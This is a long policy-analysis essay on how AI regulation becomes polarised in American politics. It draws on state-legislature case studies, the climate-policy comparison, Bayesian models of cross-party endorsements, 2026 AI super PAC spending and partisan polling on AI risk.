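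The leader's best choice changes if an opponent who wants the opposite policy will take over next year. He would spend 4 to overturn a 70% majority because he would gain 10. Above about 82%, overturning the majority would cost him more than he would gain, so he would leave it alone. She can raise support to that level for about 1.4, which makes building a consensus worthwhile. But if persuasion cost a quarter as much, he would gain by overturning even unanimous support, and she would again prefer a public that is easy to move. In Kunievsky's simulations of long rivalries, broad agreement also often survives when persuasion is expensive and gives way to an even split when it is cheap.

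The model is not based on data, and it assumes that whoever governs can steer opinion, which Carmines and Stimson deny. It also defines "polarisation" as an even split in the whole public, which need not follow party lines. It is still useful for thinking about AI legislation. A governing party that expects to change its mind about AI benefits when voters have not made up theirs. A majority that wants its safety law to outlast it should seek support well beyond the votes it needs to pass the law.

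### Four laws in three states

For evidence about legislators, the most detailed study is by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). They examined American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI had no party labels and legislators passed the first laws on it. They looked for partisan triggers, meaning features of a proposal or debate that make legislators fall back on party positions, and proposed four:

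- how supporters define the problem;
- which policy tool they choose;
- which stakeholders take part;
- which area of policy the bill falls into.

In December 2021, researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 US state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. The parties were close on broad questions. Sixty-five per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties also gave similar support to making companies carry out risk assessments for some AI products.

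Respondents divided by party when the questions turned to government. Two-thirds of Democrats (67%) preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise. The parties also divided over police use of AI, where 18% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but much less over social media recommendation systems, where the figures were 48% and 53%. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as groups to listen to, though on specific questions such as ethics or national security the two parties were equally willing to hear from academics.

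The response rate was about 2%, and the legislators who responded were probably those most interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of respondents but 54% of all state legislators. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans responded, so the survey could also miss a real gap of about 15 points between the parties, and its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that they agree.

In their case studies, Jacobson and colleagues used hearings, testimony and votes to examine how legislators handled four pieces of legislation.

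| State and year | Subject | What the law required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that assesses defendants before trial | Public access to how it works | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019, amended 2021 | AI in hiring | Notice and consent; later, reports on applicants' race | Bipartisan, then some Republican opposition |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurance pricing | Insurers to test their own systems for discrimination and report | Party line |
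| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition | A pause on purchases by police and schools, and interim rules | Bipartisan, with Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill began as an attempt to stop racial bias in software that courts use to decide who can safely go free before trial. Opponents told its sponsor, the Republican Greg Chaney, that the software did not consider race, and a spokesman for defence lawyers thought the existing bail system was the greater injustice. Chaney then argued for transparency instead, saying that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to any factor. He dropped the requirement to show that it was free of bias, and the amended bill passed with no votes against it.

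In Illinois, by contrast, legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that companies should tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and the bill left its House committee without debate. A 2021 amendment required companies that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants. It carried no penalties, and the Republican Keith Wheeler defended it as a modest first step, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it because of the burden on small businesses.

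In Colorado, very different groups testified on the 2021 insurance bill and the 2022 facial recognition bill. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and Republicans voted against it. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and the only two witnesses against it represented the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Police representatives were split. Some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, although it was stricter.

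Businesses sometimes push Republicans towards regulation. In Idaho the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, helped write the bill. Software that lets more defendants go home without bail takes customers from those companies, so they had good reason to want it regulated. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an industry threatened by AI can move Republicans towards a rule they would otherwise resist.

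### Shopping for a policy area

Legislatures divide their work into areas such as criminal justice, education and insurance, each with its own specialists, interest groups and long-running arguments. A new subject like AI could fit into several of them. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for placing a new issue in whichever existing policy area has the most favourable politics. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so legislators did not treat it purely as a crime bill. In Idaho, supporters presented their bill as a question of how government uses technology. Some sceptical legislators there began to take the problem more seriously after a civil liberties lawyer described a lawsuit over software that had mishandled the state's Medicaid decisions.

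On this account, the parties agreed less than their early cooperation suggested. Republicans could vote for notice-and-consent rules because the rules cost business little and gave some official approval to using AI, while Democrats could vote for them as a first step towards stronger ones. The agreement broke down once somebody proposed those stronger rules. It narrowed further as debates moved into areas where the parties already had positions, such as racial discrimination, and as AI companies that had once lobbied haphazardly became better organised.

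Four cases cannot show how much each trigger mattered. Colorado's two bills differed in subject, witnesses, policy tool and whether they applied to private companies or public bodies. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law. If partisan conflict stopped other AI bills in committee, this sample makes the process look more cooperative than it was. All four cases predate the release of ChatGPT.

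*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports on surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share of Republicans who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. The gap between the parties therefore halved, from 32 points to 16, in the year when AI became front-page news. Evidently, more public attention to an issue does not necessarily divide the parties right away.

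The 32-point gap in 2022 probably differs from the near-agreement among state legislators a few months earlier because the surveys asked different questions. Jacobson and colleagues asked whether to start regulating now or wait, while the local survey asked whether government should regulate AI. When Jacobson and colleagues asked about formal government regulation, the gap was 29 points. In the local surveys, too, officials of both parties expected much the same harms from AI and disagreed mainly about what to do. Politicians seem to divide more reliably over the policy tool than over the problem.

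### Climate change in America and Britain

Climate change also began as a technical subject that few voters had heard of. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but by then Republican voters had been growing more sceptical of climate science for years. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 into a measure of scepticism and compared it with an automated analysis of news coverage, including how often stories carried cues from politicians of each party.

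Merkley and Stecula concluded that Democratic leaders caused a backlash among Republicans. According to Big Think, Republican scepticism rose after Democrats appeared more often in the news in support of climate science, while changes in opinion did not predict changes in the cues. Merkley and Stecula also showed nearly 3,000 adults a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and the results supported the same conclusion. In Carmines and Stimson's account, voters had to see a difference between the parties, and on climate change many Republicans may have inferred one from Democrats' enthusiasm alone.

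Many environmentalists instead blame a campaign of misinformation by fossil fuel companies. In *Debate*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a research centre that often criticises the environmental movement, Merkley and Stecula answer that there is little evidence that the campaign reached the public directly. It may still have reached the public indirectly, by persuading Republican politicians who then gave cues of their own. Magnus finds that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate change much more than the media do.

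A comparison with evolution strengthens the case that political leaders shape public opinion on climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the best predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but had no bearing on whether they rejected evolution. Although scientists agree about both subjects, conservative doubts about the climate rose and fell with political rhetoric, while doubts about evolution don't seem to depend on what politicians say.

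In Britain, the leaders of both main parties at first supported cutting emissions. A Labour government introduced the Climate Change Act 2008, which committed the country to cutting emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050 and created an independent committee to advise on how to do it. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, had made the environment central to changing his party's image, and he supported the law. The Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, and the Commons agreed without a recorded vote.

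In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal the Climate Change Act, and Theresa May condemned the decision. The change partly fits the account of Jacobson and colleagues, because a distant target had led to arguments about boilers, petrol cars and electricity bills, much as notice and consent in Illinois had led to reports on race. But party competition, which is not among their four triggers, also mattered. Reform UK, which wanted to abandon net zero altogether, had overtaken the Conservatives in the polls. The Conservatives were losing voters to their right, and consensus with Labour had become a liability.

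The British agreement lasted 17 years, and the Act remains in force. The near-unanimous vote gave the law time to work, which American climate policy never had, but it did not bind later leaders. Advocates of AI legislation could reasonably consider that a good result and still plan for a reversal.

### What the triggers predict for frontier AI

The parties have no old quarrel about losing control of a powerful model, because the problem is new. Of the four triggers, the definition of the problem therefore gives the most hope for a cross-party law. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten American adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The agreement weakens when AI is tied to older concerns. Republicans put more weight on growth and competition with China,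 and Democrats on environmental harm. A bill that covered data centres' emissions or racial bias as well as dangerous models would bring in disputes that a narrower bill could avoid. Even the word "safety" may no longer be neutral. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

The choice of policy tool is a reason to expect more disagreement between the parties. Recent state laws on frontier AI require published safety frameworks, a requirement similar to the Illinois notice rule. Outside audits, shutdown powers and a new regulator all require government expertise, which Republican state legislators were reluctant to build. But this pattern is only a rough guide, because the FRONTIER Act, a Republican-led bill, includes audits and a suspension power, and Colorado's facial recognition law was also strict. If Illinois is the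 better precedent, Congress could agree on disclosure, and Republicans could then consider the matter closed.

Many academics can testify about the risks of frontier AI, and such testimony helped in Colorado. AI companies lobby far more effectively now than Clearview did in 2022, but they are not united against regulation. Some leaders of frontier companies have called for development to slow down so that rules can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times. That matters for Republicans, who in the survey gave more weight to companies' views than Democrats did. Banks and hospitals that have to defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking could play the role that bail insurers played in Idaho and press for tests of new models. Republican legislators already know their lobbyists.

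The theory favours placing AI safety bills under national security. Voters trust Republicans more on the military, and a bill that treats model testing as protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons gives Republicans familiar reasons to vote for it. Placing the same tests under consumer protection or civil rights would probably recreate the 2021 insurance fight. But a security bill that also promoted military AI could lose votes on the left while gaining them on the right. In the state survey, 65% of Democrats thought that the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans.

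No president campaigned for or against any of the four state laws. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and Lee found in research on the Senate that the parties move further apart on whatever a president champions. A frontier AI bill could avoid all four triggers and still divide Congress if Trump made opposing it a test of party loyalty.

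## Signals that cross party lines

A party cue mostly moves the party's own supporters. Anyone who wants a cross-party vote on AI also needs endorsements that persuade the other side, and some do this much better than others. The usual explanation comes from a roughly 40-year-old model of political advice.

### Why a sceptic's approval counts for more

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a decision maker who wants the best outcome but has only imperfect advice. He found that such a person can have good reason to prefer a biased adviser, even if biased advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to get.

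Suppose a senator thinks a new AI bill is as likely to be good as bad. Four colleagues have read it, and the senator knows from their records how often each backs good bills and bad ones. The figures in this example are invented.

| Colleague | Backs good bills | Backs bad bills | Chance the bill is good if they endorse it | Chance if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic of regulation | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
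| Neutral expert | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Enthusiast for regulation | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Frequent rebel | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The rule multiplies the starting belief by the chance that the colleague would endorse a good bill, then divides by the overall chance of an endorsement. For the sceptic, that is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.86. For the enthusiast, it is (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.54.

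The sceptic and the neutral expert are each right about 75% of bills. But the sceptic's mistakes are mostly failures to back good bills, so she is seldom wrong when she does back one. The enthusiast backs almost any bill, so her support hardly changes the senator's mind, while her refusal changes it a great deal. A safety bill would therefore be harmed more if a prominent AI safety campaigner called it worthless than if a familiar opponent of regulation did.

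Now suppose the senator is doubtful and thinks only 20 in every 100 such bills are good. The sceptic would back 12 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 bad ones, so her endorsement raises the chance that the bill is good to 60%, which is enough to win the senator's vote. The enthusiast would back 19 good bills and 64 bad ones. Her endorsement raises the chance to 23% and her refusal lowers it to 6%, so the senator votes no either way and has no reason to consult her. This makes House members' habit of turning to like-minded colleagues look more sensible than it first seems.

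Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. A biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

The argument depends on the listener knowing the adviser's record, and few voters know any senator's record on technology. It also assumes the adviser is honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal but poorly informed adviser, a better-informed one with a stronger bias, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the loyal adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser and consults the loyal one instead.

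### Republicans on climate, elections and vaccines

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, gave people articles with false information about the climate. Different groups then read the same correction from a Democrat, a Republican or a scientist. The correction worked best when it came from a Republican, who was speaking against the party's usual line. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, this was true regardless of the reader's party.

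That last detail matters because a Republican messenger could persuade Republicans for two reasons. They may be following their own side, as Cohen's students did, or they may reason, as Calvert's senator does, that a Republican would hardly say this unless it were true. Only the second would give Democrats cause to be moved more by a Republican than by a fellow Democrat.

Experiments on elections and vaccines are less able to separate the two explanations because they looked mainly at Republicans. Clayton and Willer (2023), in *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections*, found that Republicans had more faith in the 2020 election after reading Republican politicians affirm the result than after reading Democrats do so. For *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2022) showed 1,480 Republicans an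 endorsement of the Covid vaccine by prominent Republicans, one by Democrats, or none. Among the unvaccinated, intentions to get the vaccine were 7.0% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the Democratic one, and 5.7% higher than with no endorsement.

An endorsement seems to have less effect when people expect it. Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem (2024) surveyed over 1,300 Americans and found that an endorsement from Trump lowered Democrats' support for a candidate without raising Republicans' support. Learning that the candidate held typical Republican positions did raise Republicans' support. Republicans may have already assumed that Trump would back such candidates, in which case they learned nothing new from his endorsement.

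All these effects are modest, and some studies have found smaller ones. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reports that neither partisan messengers nor statements of scientific consensus did much to correct false beliefs. *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* (Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on voter trust, concludes that researchers know little about how such messages work in the real world. Participants in an experiment read the dissenting Republican once, in isolation, but outside the experiment they would also hear from the other Republicans, who disagree.

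### Sponsors from opposite wings

When a bill has one sponsor from each party, each can serve as the sceptic whose support persuades their own side. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have sponsored AI legislation together since 2023. A Republican who distrusts regulation would see Blumenthal as an enthusiast and give his support almost no weight, so Hawley's support has to persuade them.

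Hawley's support for an AI bill is less persuasive to other Republicans because they expect it, given that he has attacked large technology companies for years. The signature of a senator who usually sides with business would be stronger evidence that the bill is reasonable. Support from members who often cross party lines is also less persuasive. Brian Fitzpatrick, the Pennsylvania Republican, votes against his party so often that a colleague could fairly suppose he might have signed a bad bill too. A bill's managers may therefore gain more from one reliable partisan than from several moderates.

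Endorsements from two sceptics are much stronger evidence than an endorsement from one, if the two reached their views separately. If a second sceptic with the same record also endorses the invented bill, the senator's belief rises from 86% to about 97%. But if both took their opinion from the same lobbyist or briefing, the second endorsement adds little. Sponsors who can show that they support a bill for different reasons, one worried about cyberattacks and the other about jobs, give better evidence than sponsors who repeat the same talking points.

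Legislators advertise their cooperation with the other party because they know the public likes it. In *The Partisanship of Bipartisanship*, Westwood (2021) asks why voters do not turn against such polarised politicians. He suggests that what politicians say matters more than what they do, because constituents know very little about their positions and the laws they pass. If so, a member can get much of the credit for working with the other party without doing so, which makes a named sponsor from that party better evidence of cooperation than the word "bipartisan" in a press release.

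*Partisan Appeals to Bipartisanship* (2024) also points out that the minority party has a strong incentive to answer claims of bipartisanship with a counter-message that undermines support for the bill. Harbridge, Malhotra and Harrison (2013) argue that people praise compromise in the abstract but do not want their own representatives to compromise with the other side. A Republican voter could thus admire a Democrat who backs a Republican's AI bill but resent a Republican who backs a Democrat's.

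Resentment of this kind can end a career. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change, though climate was probably only part of the reason because he had also voted for the 2008 bank rescue. Benegal and Scruggs think that stances like his on climate may be persuasive because they are rare and politically risky. But the same risk means that politicians willing to take such stances lose office or are frightened into silence.

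Party leaders can weaken a dissenter without defeating him, by persuading voters that he was never loyal. This moves him from the sceptic's row of the table to the rebel's. Voters still believe that he backs 60% of good bills, but they now suspect that he also backs half of the bad ones, so the chance that a bill he endorses is good falls from 86% to 55%. Trump has often attacked Republicans who disagree with him, and he could do the same to one who broke with him over AI. A senator with a long conservative record on taxes, guns and judges would be the hardest to discredit.

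### The researcher who quit

Experts and company insiders usually have no party role, so if their statements are surprising, it is for reasons other than party. For example, an employee who publicly criticises their own AI company acts against a financial interest, and often against friends.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he had spent three years building models at OpenAI and Anthropic and specialised in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He wanted researchers at the companies to press for different conditions, and said that slowing the race might require agreements between laboratories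 or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress.

Coxon was a plausible sceptic, in Calvert's sense, about the need for government action, so his warning could persuade more people than the same warning from a lifelong critic of the industry. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his interview with The Wall Street Journal, he still thought Anthropic's efforts sincere, but had concluded that no company could safely build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

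Critics of the AI companies often suspect that talk of catastrophe is meant to advertise how powerful the products are. Coxon anticipated this, writing that "This is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears in public. His departure makes the suspicion less plausible, since someone who wanted to promote the company would probably have stayed.

A single resignation is weaker evidence of recklessness than it seems. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has 5,000 employees, and that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of quitting with a public warning if the company is perfectly responsible, or 1 in 500 if it is reckless. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 92% at the responsible company and nearly 100% at the reckless one. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the company was reckless should therefore raise that only to about 52% after hearing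 of one. The number of resignations is more informative, because the responsible company should expect two or three a year and the reckless one about ten. Coxon's resignation followed several others from OpenAI and elsewhere, but was among the first from Anthropic over safety.

The reply from inside Anthropic may have been the stronger signal. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment science, answered that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hubinger's reply was harder to attribute to a grievance because he still worked at Anthropic and had reason to defend it.

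It is uncertain whether any of this reaches Republican voters. Scruggs told UConn Today that partisanship increasingly influences whether people find scientists credible. AI researchers have mostly avoided this so far, but that might change if nearly all the politicians who quote them are Democrats.

### Companies that ask for rules

A chief executive who asks for regulation is speaking against the company's interest only if the rule would hurt the company. Republicans tend to give weight to companies' views, so they might be expected to notice such a request. But large developers already write safety frameworks and employ people to test their models. A law that requires every developer to do the same costs them little and may burden smaller rivals, so they could support it whether or not it made anyone safer. Their endorsement, like an enthusiast's, should raise a careful listener's confidence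 in the law only from 50% to about 54%.

Anthropic is suspected more than most AI companies of proposing rules that serve its own interests. It wants stricter regulation than OpenAI does, and supports the state laws in New York and California. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics think its policies would benefit its own business. The companies' rivalry also makes it easier for a legislator to dismiss them both, because each has a commercial reason to favour its preferred rules. A company would be more persuasive if it asked for rules that applied mainly to itself, such as an audit of its most profitable model or a pause in its own training.

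Comparing a company's words with its spending is another check. Leading the Future, a political group funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and investors in the company, campaigns for a single national framework for AI. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the group, told CNBC that it did not oppose state laws and pointed to its support for New York's law. Yet the group spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote that law, when he ran for Congress.

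### Money for both parties

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations to affiliated groups before the election from AI companies and a handful of executives and investors, and treats the whole sum as an attempt to buy influence over regulation.

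Both sides of the fight over AI regulation have set up separate arms for the two parties. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Its opponent, Public First, supports stricter rules and receives much of its money from Anthropic. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, is led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, is led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and its companion page on Public First use federal filings to show where the money went.

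| Network | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (to late November) | $10.3m | $8.2m | $18.8m | $0 |
| Public First (to late October) | $15.6m | $0 | $6.5m | $0.8m |

On these figures, Leading the Future leaned Republican and Public First leaned Democratic, but Public First's lean came from one race. It spent $13.2 million of its $15.6 million for Democrats on Bores, and outside his primary it spent more on Republicans than on Democrats. Its Republican arm had spent $7.9 million by December 1, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The two networks' own totals are higher, at more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, presumably because they include transfers to other groups and spending that does not appear in these filings.

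None of the advertisements described in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) mentions AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, because he had "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees ran similar advertisements. Such advertising cannot carry a signal about AI across party lines, and if it affects partisanship at all, it probably increases it.

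The networks' main audience was legislators, who could see which candidates had powerful backers. It is hard to tell whether the money also changed results. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future mostly backed likely winners. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that in March, American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober, who won his primary outright, while all three of Public First's candidates in Texas went to run-offs. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

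The two networks opposed each other in the Bores primary in June, which accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Bores lost, although his supporters at Public First had outspent his opponents. One race cannot show that attacks work better than praise, or that either made a difference, but this one did show other legislators that writing an AI safety law could bring an expensive campaign against them.

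In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network put between $4 million and $5 million into the Senate race of Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Carson's view that her defeat shows that support for data centres "can't help you". Carson may be right, but Republicans lost across the country. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* also cites voters' anger over the cost of living and the war in Iran. Nobody has separated the effect of AI money from these other factors. The same problem applies to Public First, which backed Democrats who did better than the Republicans it backed.

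The spending had clearer effects on the donors. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future amid protests from OpenAI's staff. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said he would not give again.

Candidates did not always side with their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams, another of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory. Other legislators have reason to take such statements seriously, because a politician who disappoints a generous donor risks losing future support.

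## How far American voters and members of Congress divide over AI

Congress had already divided over AI, mostly along party lines, before the industry's campaign money arrived. Voters were much less divided. In the autumn of 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans still gave the same answer to several questions about the dangers of AI, even though President Trump had by then called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and blamed Democrats for it.

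### Sorting the members of Congress

The fullest count of legislators comes from Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news organisation. She collected public statements and bills on AI from as many members of Congress as she could, and in June 2026 she sorted the members into three groups: generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. She usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which seeks to preserve state rules on AI. She usually counted them as positive if they wanted deregulation to speed up AI, as Senator Mike Lee of Utah did in an article calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure.

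Mathur found enough material on 256 of the 535 members of Congress, although her party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% positive.

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective", and her count of Democrats is an example. She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave her interviews and 38 sent statements. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their press officers called and wrote to say that the word was too simple. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a public event that the country might face "a revolution" over AI. After Mathur's email he sent a milder statement that called the innovation exciting, and she moved him to the mixed group.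 The extra dozen, about 9% of 134, brought the share of Democrats labelled critics in her first count to nearly 70%, which would make the two parties equally lopsided.

It isn't obvious which count is better. An office knows its member's views better than a journalist who reads press releases, but it also cares how donors and voters will see the label. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member moved from mixed to positive. Republicans in Congress seem comfortable with their party's reputation for liking AI, while many Democrats would rather avoid a reputation for disliking it.

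The database also covers fewer than half the members of Congress, and those who have said nothing about AI may be the least committed to a party position. Its labels describe attitudes to AI in general rather than to safety legislation, so a Republican who wanted faster permits for data centres and compulsory tests for frontier models could easily count as positive. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation, and Congress has approved a few AI measures almost unanimously.

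Still, the members' explanations match what Jacobson and colleagues found among state legislators, who disagreed more about government's role than about the problem. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, told Mathur that the other side wanted "a heavier hand in regulation" while he wanted a more permissive approach. This split is fairly recent. In 2024 all 24 members of a House task force, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, endorsed the same 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, blames Trump's hands-off policy for ending that cooperation. He has a partisan reason to think so, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, also described the president's leadership on AI as "critical".

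### Where voters agree

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, a gap of 16 points. Among members of Congress in the NOTUS database, the parties' shares of critics differ by about 45 points. The two measures differ too much for an exact ratio, but members look about three times as far apart as the people they represent.

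The gap among voters depends heavily on the question. The table below combines the October poll with four others from the same autumn. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online survey of 1,007 likely voters. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, reports the New York Times/Siena result on data centres. The AP-NORC poll is the one the Los Angeles Times covered. Reuters/Ipsos asked about regulation.

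| View | Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | Likely voters, September 15–16 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI needs stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, early October | 80% | 61% | 19 |
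| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Opposed to building data centres for AI | New York Times/Siena, September | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 66% | 36% | 30 |

Majorities of both parties want AI to be developed more slowly, regulated more strictly and made safe first. The parties differ most on inequality and data centres, where AI raises disagreements that long predate ChatGPT. Inequality comes closest to being a partisan conflict. 47% of Republicans opposed data centres, and some of the rest were presumably undecided, so there may not have been a Republican majority in favour.

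People agree more easily on a principle than on a bill. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents wanted government to keep AI under human control, but the question did not ask them to weigh that against anything else. When pollsters do offer a choice, the answers vary with the wording, most clearly on competition with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% of voters preferred careful development, while 20% preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, though most Republicans still chose caution. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey, most people thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China but also wanted to slow it down, so a politician could cite the survey for either position.

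Agreement between the two sides does not seem to depend on fear of catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested arguments for six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips. Respondents supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. It also tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

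That result seems to conflict with the idea that people who speak against their own interest persuade both sides, since company heads who warn about their own products should be good examples. Conservatives may suspect them of wanting rules that hurt smaller rivals, or may distrust them in general. Either way, advocates who want Republican support may do better by describing the kill switch than by warning of catastrophe.

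### Two parties passing each other

The yearly figures from Pew Research Center for people more concerned than excited about AI show when the parties changed places.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Which party is more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 |

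The views of Republican and Democratic voters on AI have crossed, and the gap between them has been widening since. The gap is still almost 50% smaller than it was three years earlier, but the parties have not settled on a shared view.

Opinion on jobs shows a similar reversal. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%, so nearly all the change was among Democrats. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

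So conservatives have not become less worried about extinction, although Pew found that conservative Republicans became much less worried about AI in daily life. Perhaps they have grown used to chatbots, or like AI better because their president champions the industry, without changing their minds about the worst case. If so, they would be less opposed to a bill that deals only with the worst case than their general attitude to AI suggests.

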